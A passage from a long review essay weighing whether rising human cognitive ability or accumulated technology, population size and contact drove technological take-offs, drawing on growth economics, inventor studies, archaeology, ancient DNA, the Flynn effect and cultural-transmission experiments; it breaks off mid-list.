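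The model deliberately leaves out population size, which makes it almost the opposite of Kremer's. It offers a possible mechanism but little evidence that the mechanism operated. Galor and Moav acknowledge that historical data are too poor for a careful test and point instead to European universities, which grew faster than the population after the eleventh century. Schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 for those born around 1900. That fits the last stage of the model, in which technology raises the return to education, but a model without selection would also predict it. Genetic evidence on past selection is a more direct test.

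### Test scores and growth across countries

In 1960 Latin America had higher incomes and more years of schooling than East Asia, but over the next four decades East Asia grew by 4.5 percent a year, faster than any other region. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) argue in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* that years of schooling are a misleading measure because a year in Peru counts the same as a year in Japan. They used mathematics and science test scores instead.

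Hanushek and Woessmann compared average test scores with growth in income per person in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. The scores came from twelve international tests given between 1964 and 2003, each with its own questions and its own group of countries. To put the scores on a common scale, they used results from the United States, which had taken part in all twelve tests and also tested its own students regularly.

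Starting income and years of schooling together explained about a quarter of the differences in growth. Adding test scores raised this to three quarters, and years of schooling then had no clear effect. The table shows the additional annual growth, in percentage points, associated with test scores one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation is measured across individual students in rich countries.

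| Comparison | Extra annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All 50 countries | 2.0 |
| Only countries in the same region of the world | 1.7 |
| Leaving out East Asia | 1.3 |
| Countries with similar openness to trade and security of property | about 1.25 |

One standard deviation is a very large difference, roughly the gap between the average student in Mexico and the average student in rich OECD countries. The United States trailed the top performers by about 0.4 standard deviations. In these estimates, a gap that size is associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points in annual growth, enough to make incomes 20 to 40 percent higher after 40 years.

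Growth might have caused the high scores, since richer countries can spend more on schools and many of the tests took place late in the period. But when Hanushek and Woessmann used only scores from before 1985 to predict growth from 1980 to 2000, the relationship was stronger, though only 25 countries had such early scores. They also note that higher spending on education does not reliably raise scores. These are good reasons to doubt that growth explains the whole relationship, but weaker reasons to doubt that something else, present all along, raised both growth and scores.

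Institutions could explain some of the link between test scores and growth. *Human Capital the Structure of Production and Growth* points out that countries that accumulate human capital quickly also tend to have deeper financial markets, stronger property rights and higher investment. Controlling for institutions cuts the estimated effect of test scores by more than a third. Hanushek and Woessmann treat the smaller estimate as a lower bound, because skilled people may have built the better institutions. But good government could equally have produced both good schools and growth, in which case even the smaller estimate might be too high.

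Comparing immigrants within one country holds institutions fixed, because they all work in the same economy. In an earlier version of the paper, Hanushek and Woessmann (2009) compared immigrants to the United States who were educated in their home country with immigrants from the same country who were educated in America. Home-country test scores strongly affected the earnings of those educated there, relative to the American-educated group. This suggests that the scores reflect something people learn at school, since inherited ability or a shared national culture should matter for both groups. People who arrived as children may differ in other ways, such as how well they speak English, but those differences would have to correlate with home-country test scores to explain the result.

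The evidence therefore supports learned skill as a driver of growth better than it supports innate ability. Hanushek and Woessmann describe cognitive skill as the product of family, schooling, individual ability and other influences such as health, and national average scores don't separate these influences. Much of what the tests measure, such as algebra, is itself accumulated technology.

Forty years of data also cannot show whether better skills raise growth permanently. Hanushek and Woessmann say it is difficult to tell a lasting effect from temporary catching up. In Nelson and Phelps's model, a country that became better at adopting foreign technology could grow faster for decades and then return to the frontier's growth rate. Most of the 50 countries were well behind the frontier in 1960, so temporary catching up seems at least as plausible as a lasting effect.

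### Why a nation's ability might matter more than a person's

Patel drew on a comparison of individuals and nations by Garett Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones. Garett Jones estimates that one additional IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for a person, but about 6 percent higher income per person for a country. Ten points would therefore go with roughly 10 percent more income for the individual and 80 percent more for the nation.

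He suggests several reasons for the difference. People with higher scores tend to save more, which gives everyone more capital to work with. They cooperate more in repeated games, and they may support better economic policies. In some kinds of teamwork, one person's mistake spoils what everyone else has done, so a worker is worth more among careful colleagues. The gap between what inventors earn and what their inventions are worth would add to the difference.

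But the national figure could also be larger because wealth raises scores. Garett Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider found in 2010 that each extra point in the average IQ of an immigrant's home country also predicted about 1 percent higher wages in the United States. Applied to whole countries, this direct effect on workers' productivity explains only about a sixth of the differences in income between them. The rest could reflect spillovers, reverse causation, and other advantages that happen to accompany high scores, but the sixfold ratio does not show how much each contributes.

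The data make this harder, because much of the research on national IQ relies on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002 and later revised. The original list covered 185 countries, but Lynn and Vanhanen had no test results for 104 of them and used averages from neighbouring or similar countries instead. Other figures came from small, unrepresentative samples. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and arrived at an average of around 80, whereas Lynn had put it below 70. Even the better figure may not mean the same thing as a score of 80 in Britain, because unfamiliarity with this kind of test lowers people's scores regardless of how well they reason.

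IQ scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. A country's average score therefore partly reflects how modern its schools and living conditions already are. Hanushek and Woessmann's data are free of the worst of these problems, because the countries in each international test answered the same questions and the recent tests sampled students carefully. But student scores are a proxy for the skills of workers, many of whom left school long before the tests.

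An average may be the wrong measure for studying invention, because only a small part of the population invents. Hanushek and Woessmann found that the share of students with basic skills and the share of very high scorers were each independently related to growth. The effect of high scorers was larger in poorer countries, even though those countries invent less, perhaps because adopting foreign technology also takes exceptional people. *Cognitive Capitalism* compares 90 countries and likewise finds that the most able group is especially important for national wealth. That group's scores also predicted the quality of institutions. Comparisons between countries can't establish whether high scores came before wealth and good institutions or after them. Studies of individual inventors and scientists offer more direct evidence.

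### Inventors and exceptional talent

The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants from every country attempt the same six problems for a score out of 42. Each additional point was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later and 4.5 percent more citations. These contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so differences in ability seem to matter even near the top of the range. Gold medallists were also far more likely than graduates of the leading doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

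However, ability alone did not determine how much contestants achieved. Those from low-income countries went on to have about a third fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and less than half as many citations. They were also less likely to become mathematicians. The Olympiad score measures developed ability, because contestants train for years and some countries train them much better than others. Someone from a poor country who reaches the same score with less coaching may have had more talent to begin with, which would make the loss of research greater than it appears from these gaps.

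Finland has unusually good data on ability because its army tests nearly all young men. Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and two Finnish colleagues linked the test scores to patents and family records. Men with higher scores were considerably more likely to become inventors, and the scores mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. Sons of richer parents were also more likely to invent, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the parents' education and the son's own score.

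The most informative comparison was between brothers close in age. They grow up with the same parents, in the same neighbourhood and usually at the same schools, yet the brother with the higher score was more likely to invent. This comes close to varying ability while holding access to accumulated knowledge fixed. It doesn't isolate innate ability, since the men took the tests as young adults, and brothers can have different teachers, friends and illnesses. But access to knowledge alone can't easily explain the result.

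American evidence suggests a larger role for access. Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were about ten times as likely to become inventors as those from the poorer half. Primary school mathematics scores predicted who would invent, but most of the gap between rich and poor remained among children with similar scores.

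Growing up around inventors seemed to matter. Children whose families moved to a more inventive area while they were young were more likely to invent, and they tended to do so in the technologies common there. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women nearby already did, but male inventors had no such effect on them. A general improvement in schooling or intelligence would not produce such specific patterns. Jones reports that girls, children of some races and children in poor neighbourhoods get less of this exposure than other children with the same early mathematics scores. Bell and colleagues call those who might otherwise have become inventors "lost Einsteins".

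The Finnish and American results conflict less than they appear to. The Finnish studies had data on adult ability and parental education, whereas the American study had only school test scores, and only for a small part of its sample. Family background may also matter less in Finland, where university is free. Finally, adult test scores partly reflect the advantages of a good childhood, so controlling for them can make family background look less important than it was.

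There are no test scores from the Industrial Revolution, so in 2015 Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used a substitute, the number of people in each French city who had subscribed to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century reference work that described crafts and machines in detail alongside philosophy and science. Cities with more subscribers for their size grew faster once French industrialisation had begun, but not before. Literacy was higher in richer places but did not predict growth. French firms in the 1840s were also more productive in places that had had many subscribers, particularly in industries where technology was changing quickly.

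This supports the idea that a small educated group mattered more for industrialisation than the average person's schooling did. It provides little evidence about innate ability, because subscribers were people with money and an interest in useful knowledge, and the purchase gave them better access to it. Subscriptions may also indicate a wider local culture of science and enterprise that helped growth in other ways, although the relationship held when the researchers controlled for several other differences between cities. The finding fits Mokyr's account of a changing connection between people who understood why techniques worked and people who used them.

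If lack of access holds back so many able people, research input could grow a great deal without anyone becoming more intelligent. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people worked full time in research when Jones wrote in 2021. Women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Félix Brouillette that removing the barriers behind this gap could raise annual US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century.

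Jones also calculates what would happen if the rest of the world developed and the number of researchers rose three- or sevenfold. Technology would eventually be 1.44 or 1.91 times as high, and if half of that gain arrived within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher. The equation gives the same results if existing researchers become three or seven times as able instead. The Olympiad results are a reason to doubt that more researchers and abler researchers are interchangeable, because if the best mathematicians produce work that others cannot, it matters who gets the chance to do research as well as how many people do.

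## Whether minds changed when technology took off

Studies of inventors and test scores cover a few generations at most, which is too short to show whether better minds caused the great accelerations in technology. If growing mental ability drove an acceleration, minds should have changed before or during it, whereas accumulated technology could have driven it without any change in minds. Archaeologists can't test the intelligence of ancient people directly, but they can date tools and measure skulls, which gives a rough timeline.

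| Years ago | Technology | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | Simple stone flakes | 400–700 ml |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | Handaxes | about 950 ml |
| 600,000 to 300,000 | Hearths, stone blades fixed to handles | about 1,200 ml |
| 300,000 to 50,000 | Pigments, bone tools, beads | 1,350–1,500 ml |
| 12,000 to 5,000 | Farming on several continents | the same or smaller |
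| 250 to the present | Industry | about 1,350 ml |

Brains and technology grew together in the first four rows, but in the last two, technology changed faster than ever before while brains did not grow. The brain volumes are rounded averages, and the species overlapped in time.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to determine when toolmakers began to depend on what earlier generations had learned. They counted the distinct steps in published descriptions of how people made particular stone tools. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that the sample included 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites.

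To learn how far a toolmaker could get without inherited knowledge, they also looked at the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, and at experiments in which inexperienced people chipped stone or flakes came off at random. These methods took one to six steps. Until 1.8 million years ago, ancient toolmakers used two to four steps, within that range. For the next 1.2 million years they used up to seven, barely outside it. After about 600,000 years ago, they used 5 to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The increase took a long time, and one of the most elaborate items is a blade made in Finland only about 10,000 years ago.

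Repeatedly forgetting how to make stone tools does not seem to be why early toolmakers made so little progress. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in time between dated African sites of the oldest widespread stone industry and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost this ability. They could still have lost many small improvements that left no trace.

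This part of the record fits both views. Brains grew substantially between *Homo erectus* and the people of 600,000 years ago, so better minds could have produced the more complex tools. But toolmakers had long used their tools to get meat and marrow, and a better diet could have supported larger brains. The dates are much too coarse to show which came first. Stone is also a small part of any toolkit, so this count would understate the abilities of people who worked mostly in wood and fibre.

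### A revolution, or a slow assembly

Around 45,000 years ago, people in Europe began to leave behind cave art, ornaments, flutes and finely worked bone. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed this to a genetic change in Africa around 50,000 years ago, which he thought gave people fully modern language or something like it. If he was right, this would be the clearest case of a better mind causing a technological take-off.

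In a 2000 review called *The revolution that wasn't*, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the idea that a single mutation 50,000 years ago led people to behave in modern ways. They argued that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern humans in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa, they found the supposed novelties appearing one at a time over more than 200,000 years. Blades, grindstones and pigment went back about 280,000 years, long-distance exchange about 140,000, and fishing and barbed bone points about 100,000, so a mutation 50,000 years ago cannot explain them.

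Minds could still have changed gradually during this slower assembly. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the braincases of *Homo sapiens* fossils and found that brains reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but reached their present, rounder shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether having a rounder brain changed how people thought. But the dates overlap with the appearance of beads and engraving, so a weaker form of the cognitive explanation is still possible despite McBrearty and Brooks's objection.

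*The acheulean handaxe* points out that many markers of modern behaviour appear at African sites 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later at different times in different places. An improvement to the brain around 100,000 years ago would explain why these markers first appeared but not why they disappeared, unless the people with that improvement died out locally.

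A falling population would explain the disappearance more naturally, since small groups can lose skills in Henrich's model. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied a version of that model to the appearance of modern behaviour. They found that this behaviour emerged in different regions at roughly the population density Europe had reached when the Upper Palaeolithic began there. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rechecked this with newer genetic estimates of population. On those figures, the African transition happened while populations were shrinking, 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, and the European one when numbers were at a historic low. Genetic estimates of ancient population differ a lot, so this is better evidence that the original match depended on the estimates used than that population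 didn't matter.

### Farming and industry

People began to farm in southwest Asia about 11,500 years ago, and independently in China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes within roughly the next five thousand years. The ancestors of the first Mexican and Chinese farmers had lived apart for well over ten thousand years by then. The same mental improvement is very unlikely to have spread through each of these populations separately at about the same time. The end of the ice age, however, affected all of them. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that ice-age climates had been too dry and too changeable for farming to be worthwhile.

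This is fairly strong evidence that no new mental ability triggered farming. It does not show that farming needed little ability, since people may have been capable of it long before the climate allowed it. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* takes roughly this position on southwest Asia, where population grew fast and people settled in large permanent communities. It relies on the hypothesis that brains had expanded earlier to cope with life in larger groups.

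Industrialisation happened too quickly for genes to explain much of it. Suppose half of the variation in some ability is heritable, and people with more of it have enough extra children to put the average parent a tenth of a standard deviation above the population average. The next generation then gains 0.05 standard deviations. Over the four generations from 1760 to 1860, the gain would be 0.2 standard deviations, or about 3 IQ points. Japan changed even faster, from a largely agricultural country in 1868 to an industrial power within two generations.

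Learned ability is a better candidate. Economic historians measure past numeracy by how often people gave their age as a round number such as 30 or 40, which suggests they didn't know it exactly. By this measure, Brian A'Hearn, Jörg Baten and Dorothee Crayen (2009) found that numeracy in western Europe had risen a great deal before 1800. So one mental ability did improve before technology took off, but people had to be taught it.

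### Did human brains shrink?

*Homo sapiens* may have had larger brains before farming than since. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports an average of 1,499 ml for 29 Upper Palaeolithic skulls and a significant reduction afterwards. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss over the last 10,000 years at about 10 percent, or 100 to 150 ml. Bodies also became smaller, but according to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, brains shrank more than would be expected from the change in body size.

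Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls in 2021 and dated the decline in human brain size to only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people had begun to store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They drew a comparison with ants. If they were right, accumulated technology partly replaced individual capacity.

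Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that the data could not support such a precise date. More than half of the skulls came from the last century, and only 23 from the period when brains supposedly shrank. Those 23 came from places as different as England, China, Mali and Algeria, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski found no decline over the period in their analysis. DeSilva's group maintained that brains had shrunk but accepted that the date was unsettled.

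The criticism seems right about the date, and it removes most of the support for the explanation about shared knowledge. The dispute does not matter much here, because neither side believes that brains grew when people took up farming, writing or industry. A 10 percent loss of brain volume also would not mean that people became much less able. Among living people, brain volume correlates with test scores at only about 0.2, so a brain one standard deviation smaller goes with a score about 3 IQ points lower. A brain can also change its wiring without changing its size.

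### Genes that predict schooling

Ancient DNA gives a more direct, though puzzling, indication of genetic change. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. They calculated polygenic scores for hundreds of traits. A polygenic score adds up the genetic variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it predicts the trait today. Migration can change a region's average score without selection, so the researchers first predicted each person's variants from their relatedness to everyone else in the sample, then tested whether adding the date when the person lived improved the prediction.

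The genetic score that predicts intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, the score for years of schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. The schooling result held up when the researchers took the variants' weights from studies of East Asians, which migration within Europe could not have biased. It barely held up with weights from comparisons within families.

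This is the best evidence so far that selection acted on something related to mental ability while technology was advancing, but it is hard to say what. Neolithic villagers had no household incomes or schools, so selection could not have acted on income or schooling directly. Variants that raise the schooling score overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. When Akbari and colleagues separated the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, both had risen, and they could not distinguish selection on one from selection on the other. They found no selection on variants linked to brain volume. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* likewise found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia over 15,000 years.

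Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that IQ tests partly measure how well someone has absorbed inventions such as counting and schooling, which is a further reason for caution. Genetic variants that help a child do well in a classroom might have helped a Bronze Age child be patient or attentive to adults, without making anyone better at solving new problems.

The size of the change is uncertain too. If a polygenic score accounts for 5 percent of the variation in test results, its correlation with those results is about 0.22, and a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of about 2.5 IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many relevant genetic variants, or it could be close to zero if the variants had different effects in ancient conditions.

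Most of the rise took place before 2,000 years ago, after which the trend falls towards zero. This gives little support to the genetic form of Galor and Moav's theory that selection prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution, although a study of all West Eurasia could miss a change confined to, say, medieval England. In Iceland, the schooling score fell during the twentieth century, while the country was getting rich. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* describes scores related to cognition as flat or slightly falling between the early Upper Palaeolithic and the Neolithic, so it isn't clear that a rise preceded farming either. If both results are right, the rise mostly came after farming had begun to change how people lived, as one would expect if new technology altered which traits were useful.

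### The rise in test scores

Researchers call the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who in 1987 documented large gains in 14 countries. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from about four million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013, and found an average gain of 2.8 IQ points a decade. Scores rose faster on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material, at 4.1 points a decade, than on tests of knowledge.

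Taken literally, this means that the average person in 1900 would score about 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn thought that was absurd, so he looked at which kinds of questions people had become better at answering. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions asking what two things have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic. To explain the difference, he cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with peasants in Soviet Central Asia. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone without schooling might answer that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Answering that both are mammals is no cleverer, but it depends on a habit of sorting things into abstract classes, which schools teach. A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of school raises scores by roughly 1 to 5 points.

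The gains have also reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. Both the rise and the fall appeared among brothers in the same families, so the cause cannot be that some kinds of families had more children than others.

Whatever the Flynn effect measures, most of the improvement came after industrialisation had started, and its likely causes include schooling, smaller families and better health. The effect is therefore good evidence that technology and institutions raise measured ability, but weak evidence on whether ability raises growth. American growth stayed steady as scores rose, which could mean either that the extra ability had no effect on growth or that it made up for ideas getting harder to find.

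### What Tasmania lost

Minds changed little during the later accelerations, so population size and contact between people are natural alternative explanations. The population account also predicts that an isolated group should lose skills. Its best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia. The archaeologist Rhys Jones, who excavated there in the 1960s, found bone points in old layers but not in recent ones, and noticed that people had stopped eating fish. He wondered whether isolation had condemned them to "a slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich's 2004 explanation had the advantage of not requiring any change in people's minds.

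Vaesen and colleagues doubt that there was a general decline to explain. Tasmanians are known to have given up only one kind of artefact, bone points, probably about 4,000 years ago. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After that date Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. They also mined and traded ochre, and had many songs and dances that took effort to learn. If having fewer teachers had forced people to drop their most difficult skills, they should not have dropped bone points first.

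In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues leave a full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and say that little in their theory depends on the Tasmanian case. They suggest considering bone points together with whatever people used them for, because losing one part can make a whole technology useless, as when a bow loses its string.

Tasmanians certainly had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians in the eighteenth century, but some of the missing tools may have spread on the mainland only after rising seas cut Tasmania off, in which case Tasmanians would never have had them to lose. Isolation would matter either way, but only actual losses support Henrich's particular mechanism, and on present evidence Tasmania is a weak example of loss. The Polar Inuit are a better example because they lost their kayaks and bows after an epidemic.

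Adrian Bell studied Tongan women learning a traditional weaving technique. He estimated the two quantities in Henrich's model, how far learners' copies typically fall short and how much their results vary, and found that the technique could quite plausibly be lost if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans did lose it after European contact and had to begin reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen, but imported cloth might explain the loss just as well as a shortage of good teachers.

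### Fishing tools on ten islands

Islands are good places to test the population account because it is relatively clear who could learn from whom. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. All ten gathered food from the sea, so their needs were similar. Kline and Boyd used ethnographic records to count the types of tool in each society and the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counts as 16.

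| Society | Population | Contact with other groups | Types of fishing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | High | 33 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

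A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies about 20 percent more types of tool for each doubling of population. Leaving out Hawaii, which is much larger than the rest, makes the relationship slightly steeper, so Hawaii isn't responsible for the whole pattern. Contact also seems to matter. Four of the five societies with a lot of contact have more types of tool than the line predicts, and four of the five with little contact have fewer.

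Kline and Boyd infer that ancient populations with similar minds may have left very different archaeological records. If so, a burst of new tools is not by itself evidence of a new kind of mind. But ten societies is a small sample, and large islands may simply have more kinds of coast to fish. The result also doesn't separate copying from other effects of a large population, such as its ability to support specialists who spend years on one craft. Their practice might produce complex tools even if everyone else's copying contributed nothing.

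### Eight tests and an argument about counting

Vaesen and colleagues looked for every study that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of going hungry or how often people moved camp, and found eight. Two supported the population account. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. (Mark Collard co-wrote both this study and the critique.) The other six studies found no effect of population after allowing for other influences. In four of them, only environmental risk was associated with toolkit complexity, presumably because people who would go hungry if they missed a seal or a salmon run make more elaborate equipment.

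Henrich and colleagues object to the count, saying that several of the six studies reuse the same or very similar data and that one contains no empirical test. They mainly object that the studies used census figures for hunter-gatherers who had extensive contact with their neighbours. A band of 200 that regularly meets a dozen other bands may be learning from thousands of people, and the theory concerns that larger number.

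This objection is fair, but it makes the population-size hypothesis harder to test. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that the relevant number also depends on how people learn, and can be much smaller than the census figure when many learners copy one teacher. If researchers cannot measure that number in most societies, defenders of the hypothesis can dismiss almost any negative result, and positive results that rely on head counts also become harder to interpret. The number is easier to measure on islands, so Kline and Boyd's study deserves more weight than its small size would suggest.

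The two groups also disagree about whether people copy the most skilled person they can find. Vaesen and colleagues cite fieldwork in which children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If everyone learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference in the model. Henrich and colleagues answer that even occasional copying of better performers restores the effect, though more slowly. Among the Aka foragers of central Africa, people say they learned most things from a parent, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. In Siberia, the sons of Khanty foragers learn basic ski designs from their parents and then adjust them. When snowmobiles put too much strain on the Khanty's traditional sledges, a stronger design that borrowed from Russian horse-drawn sledges spread between communities. Henrich and colleagues seem to be right on this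 point, but these examples show only that their mechanism can operate, not that it accounts for much of the variation between societies.

Population and contact therefore seem to influence technology, but they don't seem to be the main influences in small societies. Need and specialisation probably matter too, and all four can advance technology without any improvement in people's minds.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

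Measuring contact between groups directly would be a better test than comparing more tool counts with census figures, which is unlikely to settle much. Chemists can match obsidian and some other stones to their sources, so archaeologists could track how far materials travelled before, during and after a change in tools. If tools became simpler soon after exchange stopped, while DNA showed that the same people still lived there, a change in minds would be a poor explanation. A change in minds would be a better explanation if tools became more complex without growth in population or exchange, or a change in climate.

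Ancient DNA from outside Europe would help even more, because farming began at different times in different regions. If the variants that predict schooling became more common after farming began in every region, then technology was probably shaping selection. If they became more common before farming, the case for ability as the driver would be much stronger. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, have begun this comparison with 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They found 31 clear signals of selection on individual variants, compared with 479 in Akbari and colleagues' larger West Eurasian sample. Traits like schooling depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so the test will probably need many more skeletons, and DNA survives badly in the warm places where several of the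 first farming groups lived.

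## Experiments on whether tools improve without understanding

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have set up small artificial societies in the laboratory, in which each participant inherits an earlier participant's work and tries to improve it. Unlike archaeologists studying ancient toolmakers, they can ask participants why their designs work. If techniques improve without their users understanding them, accumulation needs less reasoning than defenders of cognitive capacity suppose. The cognitive view gains support if techniques improve only when people reason about them, or improve much faster when they do.

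### A wheel with four weights

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the experiment that most later work responds to. Students in a laboratory in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel is easier to spin when its weights are near the axle, but it gets going sooner when its top and right-hand weights sit farther out than the others, because it tips forward at the start. The best design is a compromise between these two effects.

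Seventy students took part, in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154, so by the fifth generation participants had achieved roughly 70 percent of the improvement still available after the first. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Random guessing would give 3.3.

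In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. The theories did not make the wheels improve noticeably faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both principles, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students whose inherited theory covered only one principle mostly built wheels based on that principle. They understood it better than students without a theory did, but understood the other principle worse.

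The result fits the anthropologists' account of cassava and bows well. It shows that the students' understanding did not grow, but not that they used none. Even the first students did better than chance, and their attempts clustered among promising designs. Each generation may have relied on the same rough intuition, and the experiment had no comparison group without it.

### The argument over the test

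In *The elephant in the room*, François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud defend the opposite view. They argue that researchers have concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation and neglected technical reasoning, which is the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, largely without words, and to apply what one learns to new situations. In their view, someone watching a toolmaker works out what each action does to the material, keeps the actions that matter and ignores the rest.

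The Lyon team also noticed a possible flaw in the Lille test, which they describe in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Every question offered "no difference" as an answer, and it was never correct. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time, which would have hidden some of what they knew. For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021), the team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, they found that understanding rose along with speed.

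The team then made copying harder by passing on only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) report that speed and understanding still rose, and that the designs became more alike over the generations. They take this similarity as a sign that people were reconstructing good solutions by reasoning. The result is suggestive, but designs would also become more alike if people just kept whichever wheels were fast, since fast wheels resemble one another.

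A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and also removed the "no difference" answer (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). The wheels got faster again, but test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of the wheels people built. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. However, everyone after the first person had read the theory before theirs, so the theories could have improved as the wheels did, by copying and small corrections, without each person working out more than the last.

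All three teams found that wheels improve, but their findings on understanding depend on how they measured it. Even a clear rise in understanding would not show what made the wheels improve, since people who inherit fast wheels also have better examples to learn from.

Osiurak and two colleagues have since extended their claim in *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, which argues that people need causal understanding even to copy someone else's use of a tool, so copying and reasoning are not really alternatives. A brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, supports this. It found that brain areas linked to technical reasoning are active while people watch toolmaking.

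Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, replies that "technical reasoning" needs a clearer definition. If it is just ordinary reasoning about physical things, the experiments show only that modern Western adults reason when they handle tools. If it is a special kind of thinking, activity in particular brain areas is not enough to prove it. Heyes is equally critical of the other side for defining copying as matching someone's behaviour without saying how the mind does it.

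### Taking away the pattern

Another way to measure what reasoning contributes is to give people a task in which it cannot help. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, did this online with 450 people in chains of five. There were three versions of the task:

- Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
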